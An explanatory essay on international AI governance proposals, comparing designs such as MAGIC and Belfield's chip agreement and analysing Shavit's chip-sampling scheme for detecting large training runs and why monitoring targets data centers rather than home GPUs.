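A companion proposal, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), describes closed facilities on an isolated network, with security clearances for staff and regular tests for weaknesses. The laboratory would hire researchers from around the world to study how to control powerful AI. A global cap would limit training compute for everyone else, so the laboratory would not have to hurry to stay ahead. Miotti and Wasil also proposed a separate treaty to impose the cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety*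 (2025) cites this treaty proposal together with MAGIC.

MAGIC would end the race between companies, which other plans only try to regulate. It would also give inspectors a simpler rule to apply, since any run above the cap outside the laboratory would be illegal, regardless of its safety tests. The rule resembles Yudkowsky's moratorium, except that it exempts an official project. The plan depends on the laboratory knowing when to stop, and Yudkowsky would object that the laboratory could still build the superintelligence he wants to prevent.

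Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically possible or which rules would enforce it. They present the laboratory as a goal. Daniel Dewey had earlier proposed a joint project with a monopoly over dangerous AI, in the spirit of the Baruch Plan for nuclear energy. Maas and Villalobos report that he conceded the project might be politically impossible.

People often call plans of this sort a "CERN for AI", but the phrase covers nearly opposite ideas. Maas and Villalobos describe a plan by LAION, an open-source AI network, for a publicly overseen research center with at least 100,000 advanced AI processors. It would support open-source work, whereas MAGIC would share its discoveries only after showing that they were safe. Both are joint research by function, but that category gives little indication of who may use the results.

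### Belfield's four institutions built on chips

A year later, Belfield combined several of these ideas in a scheme that relies on access to advanced AI chips at every stage. Its four parts would support each other, but governments could start building them separately.

1. **National regulation.** A company planning a run above about $10^{26}$ FLOP would notify its government and, later, might need approval. Companies that refused could lose permission to assemble large clusters.
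2. **An International AI Agency.** This is Belfield's IAEA for AI. It would harmonize the national rules, monitor whether countries and companies followed them, and promote access to AI. Inspections of data centers would come last, after years of testing methods that reveal less.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members would not export large quantities of the best chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material.
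4. **An allied project.** The United States, its allies and leading companies would jointly pay for the largest clusters and train frontier models on them.

The chips agreement is the most original part because, unlike ordinary export controls, which block a country based on its identity, Belfield's version would give the country a way to regain access. He thinks withholding chips would work because they become outdated too quickly for a country to buy ten years' supply in advance. He also thinks a basic register could begin with reports from only six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The register could grow into a full record of custody, so that if a chip disappeared, its last recorded owner would be held responsible.

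Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling and efforts to build rival supply chains, though he considered smuggling relatively small in 2024. MIRI's later estimate of smuggling into China makes his view of its scale harder to accept. Belfield also expects resentment from countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips but had no frontier AI regulation.

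Belfield prefers the F-35 fighter program to CERN as a model for the allied project, because CERN's physics has little military use and frontier AI has a great deal. In the F-35 program, partner countries contributed different amounts and received different levels of access. He ranks the allied project against a private one and a purely national one, placing it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resisting misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and the one for peacefulness is questionable because he excludes China from the project. A Chinese government might see little difference between an American AI program and one that Japan and Europe also helped fund. Unlike MAGIC, the project would not begin by banning all others. Other projects would join it gradually, and agreements with adversaries would come at the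 end.

Belfield says his agency would mainly differ from Trager's organization by monitoring companies and data centers rather than certifying countries, though he sees this as a matter of degree. He also points out that the nuclear agency his plan is modeled on has a non-proliferation treaty behind it, while the aviation body Trager's is modeled on does not. But Trager and colleagues add their own export restrictions on chips, so the two plans treat outside countries more similarly than their models suggest.

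### The designs side by side

| Design | Who is regulated | Who inspects | What compute monitoring is for | What happens to states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | Countries and, through their laws, developers | Depends on the version, from self-reporting to inspection of data centers | Detecting large training runs, if countries agree to monitoring | They may lose access to AI, chips or markets |
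| Commission, Collaborative and Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Nobody | Nobody | Not needed | They may miss out on shared technology |
| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | Countries, which license their companies | National regulators inspect companies; the organization audits countries | Checking that a company used the hardware it declared | Members refuse their AI products and may refuse them chips |
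| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Everyone except the joint laboratory | Left open | Finding runs above the global cap | Left open |
| Agency and Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Frontier developers and the countries that host them | National regulators and, later, the agency | Finding undeclared runs and tracing chips | They cannot import large numbers of the best chips |

An invented case shows how the designs would work if someone broke the rules. A company in Ruritania owns 50,000 H100s and starts a training run of $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP without a license. The government knows and does nothing. At 40 percent of their rated speed, the chips will finish in about 116 days.

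Under Trager and colleagues' plan, Ruritania has a certificate and is now breaking its conditions. The organization audits governments, so it will probably learn of the run from the finished model, unless its auditors happen to visit in those four months or somebody tips them off. It can then withdraw the certificate. Car makers and software firms that had nothing to do with the run lose foreign customers and complain to their government, which may punish the company to get the certificate back. That would discourage a second run, but the first model would still exist, and someone might already have copied it. Ruritania could also transfer the project to its army on the first day and claim that the rules never applied.

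Belfield's agency would have a better chance of noticing the run in time. A chip register would show that the company had enough hardware for it. Monitors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a slow reply would suggest that a chip was busy with undeclared work. None of this would stop the run, because the 50,000 chips are already in Ruritania. Members could only refuse to sell more, so the company would finish this model and fall behind on the next. Belfield also mentions chips that would stop working without regularly renewed permission. Members could use these to end the run in progress if the feature were secure and every chip in the cluster had it. If Ruritania had stayed outside the agreement from the start, the company would have had to smuggle the chips in.

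If Ruritania had joined MAGIC, no government could have licensed the run, so Ruritania's decision to ignore it would plainly breach the moratorium. Somebody would still have to find the cluster and shut it down, and Hausenloy and colleagues leave the rules for that to others. If Ruritania had not joined, it would have broken no promise. The members could then hope that their laboratory stayed ahead, though a laboratory created to work carefully is badly placed to win a race against a less careful one. They could also impose sanctions or consider force, as the MIRI draft treaty later did.

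### Would several bodies weaken each other?

As researchers separated more jobs, their plans seemed to need more organizations. People had debated the danger of dividing governance among many bodies before 2023. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) looked for lessons in history and drew on research into the fragmentation of climate and environmental governance. A company might face conflicting standards, and a government might take its case to the most lenient body. If two agencies each assumed that the other was watching a data center, it might go unwatched.

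Ho and colleagues were open to combining some of their four organizations. They thought one institution could easily house both the Commission and the Safety Project, and that the Collaborative could take over the Safety Project's research. Maas and Villalobos left open whether AI needs one central institution, a body with two missions like the IAEA, or a small new organization that coordinates existing ones.

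Aviation's record suggests that having many bodies is not a problem in itself. Regional bodies, airlines and airports add their own checks to those of ICAO and the national authorities, and Trager and colleagues say this network makes flying safer than its separate parts could. But its members share minimum standards, and it is usually clear which authority can ground a plane. In Ruritania's case, splitting research from inspection would do little harm, but splitting the power to withdraw a certificate from the power to stop chip exports could do a lot, because Ruritania could lose its certificate and still receive chips, or the reverse.

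Centralizing AI governance also has dangers. Maas and Villalobos report a criticism by Jeremy Howard, an AI educator, that central control over frontier AI would favor the companies that already lead and anyone willing to steal their models. Of the proposals, MAGIC would centralize authority the most, and if its managers made a serious mistake, no independent frontier laboratory could notice it. A single organization open to every country would also have to wait for very different governments to agree.

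Trager and colleagues would avoid that wait by allowing a small group of countries to start and admitting others later. Belfield expects his agency to consist of American allies without China, because of the rivalry between the two powers, China's anger over the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. China could respond with its own agency and certificates. If Ruritania lost its Western certificate, it could then apply for a Chinese one. Existing export-control groups address this problem with a "no undercut" policy, under which members agree not to supply a buyer that another member has refused, but that policy would not bind a second group.

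## How many chips must inspectors check to detect a large training run?

Most of the agencies proposed in 2023 would have needed a way to find out whether a company had trained a forbidden model. Shavit described the most detailed method of the time in a paper he posted a week before the pause letter. Inspectors would check a random sample of about 2 percent of the world's AI chips each year. He estimated that this would take slightly fewer inspectors than the IAEA has.

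The scheme is designed for developers who would break a rule only if they could still appear to comply. Inspectors would treat an open refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as auditors do when a company won't show its books.

### Fingerprints, records and a directory

During a training run, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. Shavit proposes that chip makers install firmware that pauses the chip at random moments, copies those weights to the owner's storage and computes a hash of them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, and changing a single number in the file produces a different one. The chip keeps the hashes in a log that the owner cannot alter. Inspectors can read this log without learning the weights, because a file cannot be reconstructed from its hash. Each snapshot briefly stops the chip, and perhaps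 the whole cluster, so he suggests taking one only every ten days on average.

An inspector cannot tell from a hash alone whether the chip was helping to train a huge model or a tiny one. Developers would therefore have to keep a record of every training run, containing the settings, the training data in the order the chips used it, and full copies of the model from several points during the run. For each hash inspectors find, the developer would have to produce the record of a run that leads to the hashed weights. One chip holds millions or billions of weights, so two different runs will practically never produce the same set. Once inspectors accept a record, they can calculate how much computation the run took, examine the data and test the finished model.

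Developers would not want to show these records to a foreign inspector, so the checks would take place on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer would load the record onto the cluster, which would check that it matches hashes the developer submitted earlier and repeat parts of the training. The cluster would report only whether the record passed.

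Inspectors would draw their sample from a directory of chip owners, like the register described earlier. They would examine each sampled chip in person, comparing its serial number with the directory, reading its log and looking for tampering. The visit matters because a skilled attacker with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic security, but usually not without causing damage that an inspector can see. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in the building could send the server to a neutral site.

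### The sampling formula

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in the forbidden run and logged a snapshot of it. Shavit calculates how many chips they must check in each inspection period:

$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T}\cdot\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-x)}, \qquad \text{where } x = \frac{H}{aT}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-fT_m}}{C}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in his worldwide example |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | Chips to check in each period | About 19,000 (the result) |
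| $x$ | Chance that a randomly chosen chip carries evidence of the run | About 1 in 8,300 |
| $p$ | Desired chance of catching the run | 90 percent |
| $H$ | Training compute above which the rule applies | $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| $a$ | FLOP that one chip performs in a day | $2.59 \times 10^{20}$ |
| $C$ | Chips in the pool | 10 million |
| $T$ | Length of the run | 30 days |
| $T_m$ | Length of an inspection period | 30 days |
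| $f$ | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

The run needs $H/(aT)$ chips, and dividing that number by $C$ gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip is one of them. The chance that a chip has logged at least one snapshot during the period is $1-e^{-fT_m}$, which is 95 percent in the example.

When the run uses only a small share of all chips, the formula becomes much simpler:

$$\text{samples per year} \approx 365 \times \ln\frac{1}{1-p} \times \frac{aC}{H\left(1-e^{-fT_m}\right)}.$$

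The number of chips inspectors must check hardly depends on the length of the run, $T$. A developer who trains more slowly needs fewer chips at a time, but inspectors get more rounds of sampling before the run ends. Shavit found that making a run up to 100 times longer reduces the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, and that spreading it over more chips makes detection more likely.

His example is set several years after 2023. The world has 10 million AI chips, more than five times the stock of 2022, and each performs $3 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second, three times as many as an H100. A run of $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP then takes about 1,270 chips for 30 days, or one chip in every 7,900. Allowing for chips without a snapshot, one in 8,300 carries evidence. For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, inspectors must check 2.3 times that many, about 19,000 a month. Over a year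 this comes to

$$365 \times 2.303 \times \frac{2.592\times10^{20} \times 10^{7}}{9.9\times10^{24} \times 0.950} \approx 232{,}000.$$

Shavit supposes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four each working day, especially if owners brought the chips to a central place. At that rate, the checks would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active at the IAEA in 2021. The whole organization would be larger, because this figure excludes the people who would run the trusted clusters, repeat parts of the training and watch the chip factories.

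Inspectors must sample from all the world's chips because a government could make several companies contribute chips to one secret run. A national regulator checking a single company needs far fewer checks. If the company owns 100,000 H100s, the same rule requires 771 checks a year, which one inspector could do. Raising the certainty from 90 to 99 percent only doubles the number of checks.

### The same calculation with the chips of 2026

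The number of checks depends on $a \times C$, the total capacity of the world's chips. If every chip became twice as fast, a forbidden training run would need half as many chips, so inspectors would have to check twice as many to find one used in the run.

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. Detecting a run of $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP among all 20 million would take about 154,000 samples a year, or 154 inspectors. Shavit's example requires more because it assumes 10 million faster chips, equivalent to 30 million H100s.

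However, computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the world passed his assumed capacity around the middle of 2026 and will end the year with the equivalent of about 52 million H100s. The table shows how many inspectors each threshold would then require if each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year.

| Threshold | Shavit's example (30 million H100s) | End of 2025 (20 million) | End of 2026, projected (52 million) |
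|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 2,290 | 1,530 | 3,970 |
| $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 232 | 154 | 401 |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 23 | 15 | 40 |
| $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP (Grok-3) | 5 | 3 | 9 |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and it leaves out smaller chip makers. It also compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, while Shavit counted 16-bit operations. This choice hardly affects the comparison between chips, but it affects the number of inspectors needed. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit, and the major laboratories now use 8-bit arithmetic for training. If a developer did the whole run in 8-bit, it would need half as many chips, and detecting the run would take about 800 inspectors instead of 401.

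A higher threshold requires fewer inspectors. Nine inspectors could look for runs the size of Grok-3's, the largest in the earlier tables. At the limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, sampling would take almost 4,000 inspectors, 14 times as many as the IAEA has. The draft relies on continuous access to declared facilities rather than sampling.

To hold capability constant, governments would have to lower the limit by a factor of three each year to offset better training methods, on the estimate cited earlier. With capacity also growing 2.6-fold a year, the number of inspectors would grow almost eightfold a year, from 401 at the end of 2026 to about 3,100 a year later and 24,000 the year after that. Shavit acknowledged that both trends would increase the work, but argued that the most worrying runs may be those near the frontier, which should remain detectable with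 few samples. That argument works well for a rule meant to reveal the newest and largest models, but it is little help for a ban that must last for decades.

### Limits of the guarantee

The formula guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold, $H$. A snapshot from the first $H$ operations doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped before exceeding the threshold, so inspectors need a snapshot from later in the run. In the example, 232 inspectors are therefore enough to guarantee catching a run of about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4's. Shavit says they can catch a run of $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, but by his own definition that would require halving $H$, which takes 463 inspectors. He thinks missing a violation of less than twice the threshold may matter little, since models improve slowly with extra compute.

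Detection may also come as late as 30 days after the run ends, when the model already exists and somebody may have copied it. Inspectors could catch a run in progress by setting $H$ at a fraction of the real limit and sampling continuously, but at a tenth of the limit they would need ten times as many checks. For an agreement between countries, a month's delay may be acceptable early in a pause. It matters more later because, as Gan found, growth in compute lets a cheater catch up with the leader sooner.

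Some chips would be outside the scheme. Many that companies had already sold lacked the security features that the logging requires, and engineers might not be able to add them afterwards. Shavit hoped these chips would matter less as newer ones overtook them, but that works only if chip makers put the features into the newer ones. Until they do, companies will keep selling chips that lack them.

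Firmware can't reliably distinguish training from other heavy computation, so until it can, owners would also have to exempt some chips from logging. The guarantee would then cover only the chips owners had agreed to have monitored, and governments would have to press owners to include more over time.

### Is the training record genuine?

The scheme fails if a developer can fake a training record that makes the weights from a forbidden run look like the product of a harmless one. Shavit called the problem of ruling this out "Proof-of-Training-Transcript" and left it unsolved.

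Inspectors can't simply repeat the whole run. That would cost as much as the original, and small hardware errors make even two honest repetitions drift apart. He therefore built on a method by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, who wanted to help the real creator of a model prove ownership against a thief. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the creator saves copies of the model during training. A checker picks a few pairs of neighboring copies, $W_i$ and $W_{i+k}$, and repeats only the $k$ steps between them. If the repetition gives $W'_{i+k}$, the checker accepts the segment when

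$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert < \epsilon,$$

where the tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for hardware errors.

Other researchers soon found ways to fool the original test, and catching a dishonest developer is harder than catching a thief. A thief has the finished model and the training data but no record of the run, and wants to forge one with less computation than the original training took. A dishonest developer can start from the true record, and a government that badly wanted a secret model might pay for twice the computation to hide it.

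Inspectors have some advantages too. The developer must submit the record without knowing which tests inspectors will run, and Shavit suggests keeping some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods. The rules could require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate. They could also require the developer to commit to the settings and data before training starts, before it can know which weights the chips will log.

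That commitment is difficult with reinforcement learning because the model learns from the results of its own attempts, so the training data doesn't exist beforehand. Shavit saw no obvious solution. The problem has become more serious since 2024, when developers began using much more reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models.

Four months later, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposed tests for false records. Inspectors would look for odd jumps in the model's error during training and plot how far the weights moved between saved copies. They could then rerun a suspicious segment and compare the mismatch with the distance the weights had moved. These tests depend on the developer handing over the full record, so engineers would still have to build versions that protect trade secrets.

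Cost could also decide whether anyone accepts the checks. Owners would lose time saving snapshots, store copies of models that can each take up terabytes, and pay for training to be repeated. Shavit thought developers would accept an extra cost of 1 percent much more easily than one of 20 percent.

### What later researchers kept and changed

By 2025, researchers were proposing to do much of the monitoring outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for one country to check another. Inspectors could use features inside the chip, tap the connections between chips, measure power use, protect whistleblowers, interview staff or rely on intelligence agencies. If a developer defeated one method, another might still expose it.

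The team, most of them at the research organization RAND, thought features inside the chip might eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But a government may not trust a chip from a rival's supplier, and owners might have to replace chips whose security was too weak. Some external devices could work with existing chips, which would ease Shavit's problem with old stock. Inspectors could use power meters to check whether the declared jobs add up to all the work a data center did, much as nuclear inspectors check a country's accounts of its uranium.

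Baker and colleagues kept the idea of repeating parts of the declared work. But they still listed detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem, more than two years after Shavit had described it. They expected a determined state could get around all the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews need less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

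*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a detailed design for one of the external devices. It would hash all the data entering and leaving a data center instead of the weights on each chip. The owner would store the data, and inspectors could later ask for the original behind any hash and check it in a secure facility. Optical splitters would let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other might have altered. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

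Random sampling survives in this design, though inspectors now sample records instead of chips. If a fraction $q$ of the records is false, checking $k$ of them finds at least one false record with probability

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96 percent chance of noticing that 0.1 percent of the records are false, however much data passes through. In Shavit's result, the number of checks grows with the world's capacity, but the mathematics is nearly the same. His inspectors look for a run of fixed size, which becomes a smaller share of the total as capacity grows. A fixed share of 0.1 percent instead amounts to more computation as capacity grows. For 100,000 H100s running at full speed for a month, it is less than it took to train GPT-3, but for a million H100s it is enough to train PaLM.

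The device would make it hard to get the results of a forbidden run out of the building unnoticed, but it would not directly stop the run. That makes it less useful against a developer who only wants to run the model inside. Cankaya and colleagues plan to tap the data center's internal connections as well. They leave it to other researchers to repeat the declared work exactly and to search for hidden data centers.

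The comparison of eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives some idea of which methods have lasted. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Five would use cryptographic proof of training, repetition of declared work, or both. The comparison has no category for random sampling of chips. For the draft treaty and similar plans, Koopmanschap and Barten expect continuous monitoring to be enough at declared sites, because inspectors who can't get a clear answer can have the power cut.

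Sampling has one advantage over rules that exempt small clusters. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), warn that developers may learn to spread one large run across many clusters, each too small to need monitoring. Shavit's scheme would still work if those chips were in the directory and kept logs, because inspectors sample individual chips wherever they are.

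*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to check limits on research as well as training, and warns that others could misuse the monitoring methods or learn from the work how to evade them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the United States test monitoring methods on its export controls before anyone relies on them in a treaty. For example, it could audit how much computing capacity cloud companies supply to each customer. Shavit's guess of 1,000 chips per inspector also needs to be tested in practice.

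Undeclared chips remain the weakest point. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. These counts are probably in H100-equivalents, since the total matches Epoch's figure in that unit. A run of $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP needs about 3,800 H100s for 30 days at full speed, roughly a thousandth of the 3.4 million. If the chips used for the run are missing from the directory, inspectors could check every chip listed and still not find it.

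## Why did researchers limit monitoring to large data centers instead of all GPUs?

Yudkowsky had asked for tracking of every GPU sold, which would include the cards in gaming computers. The researchers who designed monitoring schemes mostly covered only the AI chips in large data centers. Gaming cards are scattered among millions of owners and are poorly suited to the largest training runs. Checking them would also mean watching what people do on their own computers.

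### The narrow scope was not an answer to Yudkowsky

The work behind the exemption predates critics' attacks on the *TIME* essay. More than three months before ChatGPT's release, Heim and Anderljung (2022) advised a British government review in *Future of Compute Review*, on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford. GovAI emphasized the risks from advanced AI systems that depend on large amounts of compute.

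The review, the UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), came out on 6 March 2023. Heim, Anderljung and three others thought it had missed an opportunity. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK’s Future of Compute Review*, complained that it had one short paragraph on the new risks of compute-intensive AI and no recommendations for reducing them. They made four suggestions:

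- The planned national computing service for researchers should attach more conditions to larger amounts of compute, such as outside review.
- AI companies should report training runs above a very high threshold, and might later need a license for them. Willing companies could try out the reporting first.
- Compute providers should check who their customers are when they use very large amounts for AI. The five expected this to affect only a handful of customers.
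- The national service should also give academics access to companies' finished models, so that they could study a frontier model without training one.

They wrote that such governance "need not even touch most uses of compute in AI research". Their undated response doesn't mention the pause letter, the *TIME* essay, or GPT-4, which OpenAI released eight days after the review. They probably finished it before any of these appeared.

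Shavit posted his paper about nine days before the essay. He explains in a revision of 30 May 2023 that enforcing rules on small-scale AI through hardware would require surveillance of people's personal computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". The revision cites neither the letter nor the essay, but it does cite the then-unpublished survey by Sastry and colleagues, several of whom Shavit thanks for comments. Four of the five people who answered the British review also worked on that survey. The narrow scope therefore seems to have come from a small group of researchers who read one another's drafts.

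Some later work responded to critics, though not to Yudkowsky. In 2023, policy analyst Adam Thierer and AI educator Jeremy Howard warned that controls on computing could threaten civil liberties and concentrate power. Sastry and colleagues cite both in their February 2024 survey and reply that such dangers are greatest if governments control all computing at every scale, which is not what the survey means by compute governance.

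### How many GPUs, and how many owners?

NVIDIA says that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. That is 7 million AI chips in about three years, though Epoch AI notes that both numbers exclude China. Market analyst Jon Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* counts 12.5 million graphics cards for PCs in the second quarter of 2026 alone. His *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y* puts the quarter's total at 75.5 million, including the GPUs in laptops and other PCs. Shipments can differ from sales, as PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) points out.

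Graphics cards outnumbered data-center AI chips by more when researchers first made the argument. For 2022, Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-center AI chips were less than 1 percent of the most advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The consultancy Deloitte roughly estimates that chip makers will sell just under 20 million chips for generative AI in 2026. At the current rate they will also ship about 50 million graphics cards, which would outnumber the AI chips by only about 2.5 to 1. A government that can register the AI chips each year could probably register the graphics cards too, for a total of about 70 million.

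The better reason for exempting small owners is that a few companies own most AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A regulator could account for most of the total by contacting those five companies. Shavit thinks the data-center operators who buy most AI chips are well suited to reporting transfers and receiving inspectors. He would exempt individuals who buy a few chips, as long as they remain a small part of the market.

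Gaming cards would be much harder to track than chips in large data centers. Peddie expects about 193 million graphics cards to be in use by 2030. If inspectors checked 2 percent of them each year, as in Shavit's example for AI chips, they would make almost 4 million checks a year, many of them in people's homes. Owners also sell their cards to strangers, give them away and leave them in cupboards, so many entries in a register of cards would soon be wrong.

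### What slow links cost

Shavit left out gaming cards because they exchange data with other chips much more slowly than data-center chips do. The H100, a data-center chip, can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 64 for the RTX 4090 gaming card.

Training Chinchilla, DeepMind's model with 70 billion parameters, illustrates the effect of this difference. This example assumes that each chip or group of chips works on its own share of the text, then sends the others one correction for every parameter. At two bytes per correction, that is 140 gigabytes. If the developer adjusts the model after every 3 million tokens, training on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 467,000 adjustments. The table shows how long the exchanges alone would take if each one meant sending the corrections once at full speed.

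| Connection | Gigabytes per second | One exchange | All 467,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, fastest link | 900 | 0.16 seconds | 20 hours |
| RTX 4090 | 64 | 2.2 seconds | 12 days |
| 100-gigabit line between data centers | 12.5 | 11 seconds | 60 days |
| Fast home internet (1 gigabit) | 0.125 | 19 minutes | 17 years |

The arithmetic alone would take about 190 H100s 90 days. Gaming cards in one building would need twelve more days, which would not stop a determined developer. Their limited memory would add to the delay. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, so this model's weights alone would fill six cards, which would have to exchange intermediate results many times within each adjustment. Shavit adds that data-center chips usually use less energy for the same work, and that license terms often prevent companies from putting gaming cards in data centers. He cites experiments suggesting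 that large-scale training on such cards may be possible, but substantially slower and more expensive.

Slow internet connections come close to ruling out training on computers in people's homes. The computers would spend seventeen years waiting to exchange results, which would make the run pointless unless developers found a way to exchange them much less often.

### The case for compute, and its safeguards

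Sastry and colleagues give the fullest argument for monitoring AI chips, which rests on four properties of compute. Large clusters are *detectable* because of their size and power use. Compute is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is *quantifiable* because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Its *supply chain is concentrated* in a few companies. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and skilled people no higher than medium on any.

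Computing chips are excludable, meaning that their owner can stop others from using them. An owner can disconnect a chip, and even a hacker who breaks into a cluster loses access when the owner notices. Algorithms are harder to control because nobody can take one back once people have read how it works. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption. Skilled people are hard to measure, and governments that respect privacy and freedom of association can't keep a register of what those people know.

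A gaming card at home has few of these advantages. It is as easy to count at the factory as an H100, and few companies design either one. But it draws no more power than a small heater, and the person who could switch it off is the one whose use of it the government would want to control. The argument for monitoring data centers therefore doesn't automatically extend to all GPUs.

Governments could use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, to steer resources towards useful projects, or to enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues survey methods for each without endorsing them all, and they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable. Several of them work at OpenAI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, calls it "healthy" to suspect that the survey favors AI developers.

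The survey is frank about the dangers. Besides the threat to privacy, a government file on every company's clusters would attract spies. Companies might use the rules against competitors, and officials might use them against dissidents. A remote off switch inside a chip could help a hacker as well as a regulator. Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards:

1. Leave out small-scale AI computing and all computing unrelated to AI.
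2. Collect as little information as possible, and develop technology that can confirm compliance without revealing anything else.
3. Restrict compute in advance only where the harm could be too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, as in a catastrophe.
4. Review the thresholds and the lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
5. Limit in law what regulators may ask for, and provide for appeals to courts, protection of whistleblowers and public reports.

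The first safeguard is the strongest answer to critics like Thierer and Howard, because a rule that never reaches home computers can't expose what people do on them. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the 2023 US plan to require identity checks on foreign customers who rent enough compute for a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. They say such a run would have cost at least $100 million at the time, but their calculation is for a run the size of GPT-4's. At the same prices, $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost more than $500 million, so no individual, university or ordinary start-up would reach the threshold by accident.

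The first and fourth safeguards could conflict. Sastry and colleagues admit that the line between consumer hardware and dangerous hardware may blur, and that developers could in principle train a large model on many linked gaming cards. If that became practical, an annual review could recommend adding the cards to the list. Sastry and colleagues instead suggest that governments may then need to rely more on tools other than compute. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research so that home computers never become dangerous. The disagreement is over whether it is worse to lose control of some AI development or to stop people from publishing better methods.

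### Better algorithms shorten the time

Sastry and colleagues concede that better training methods weaken monitoring every year. The next table starts from GPT-4 and assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year and that training methods improve threefold a year, the rate MIRI's researchers cite.

| Year | H100s to match GPT-4 in 90 days | H100s for a frontier run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
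| 2023 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| 2024 | 2,100 | 26,000 |
| 2025 | 710 | 102,000 |
| 2026 | 240 | 410,000 |

The projection for 2025 is close to the 148,000 H100s that a run like Grok-3's would have needed. Each year it gets easier for inspectors to find the newest and most capable models, because those models take ever larger clusters, but harder to prevent anyone from building another GPT-4.

Sastry and colleagues therefore say that the damage depends on whether *relative* or *absolute* capability matters more. If the main danger comes from abilities that nobody has seen before, regulators can concentrate on the few companies at the frontier. If a fixed level of ability is dangerous whatever else exists, monitoring only delays its spread. Suppose that the first model to reach that level needs $N$ chips, that nobody monitors clusters of up to $n$ chips, and that better methods reduce the number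 of chips needed by a factor $a$ each year. The delay in years is then

$$t = \frac{\ln(N/n)}{\ln a}.$$

Assuming a threefold improvement each year and MIRI's limit of 16 H100s, the delay for GPT-4's 6,400 H100s is five and a half years, ending in late 2028. For a model that took 148,000 H100s, the delay is a little over eight years. Faster chips shorten these delays unless regulators measure clusters by capacity instead of counting chips.

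Progress also comes in jumps. A tenfold saving in compute, like the one Epoch roughly estimates for reasoning models, removes about two years of the delay at once. Shavit would respond to better methods by gradually monitoring smaller training runs, but the minimum size has to stay above what a home computer can train.

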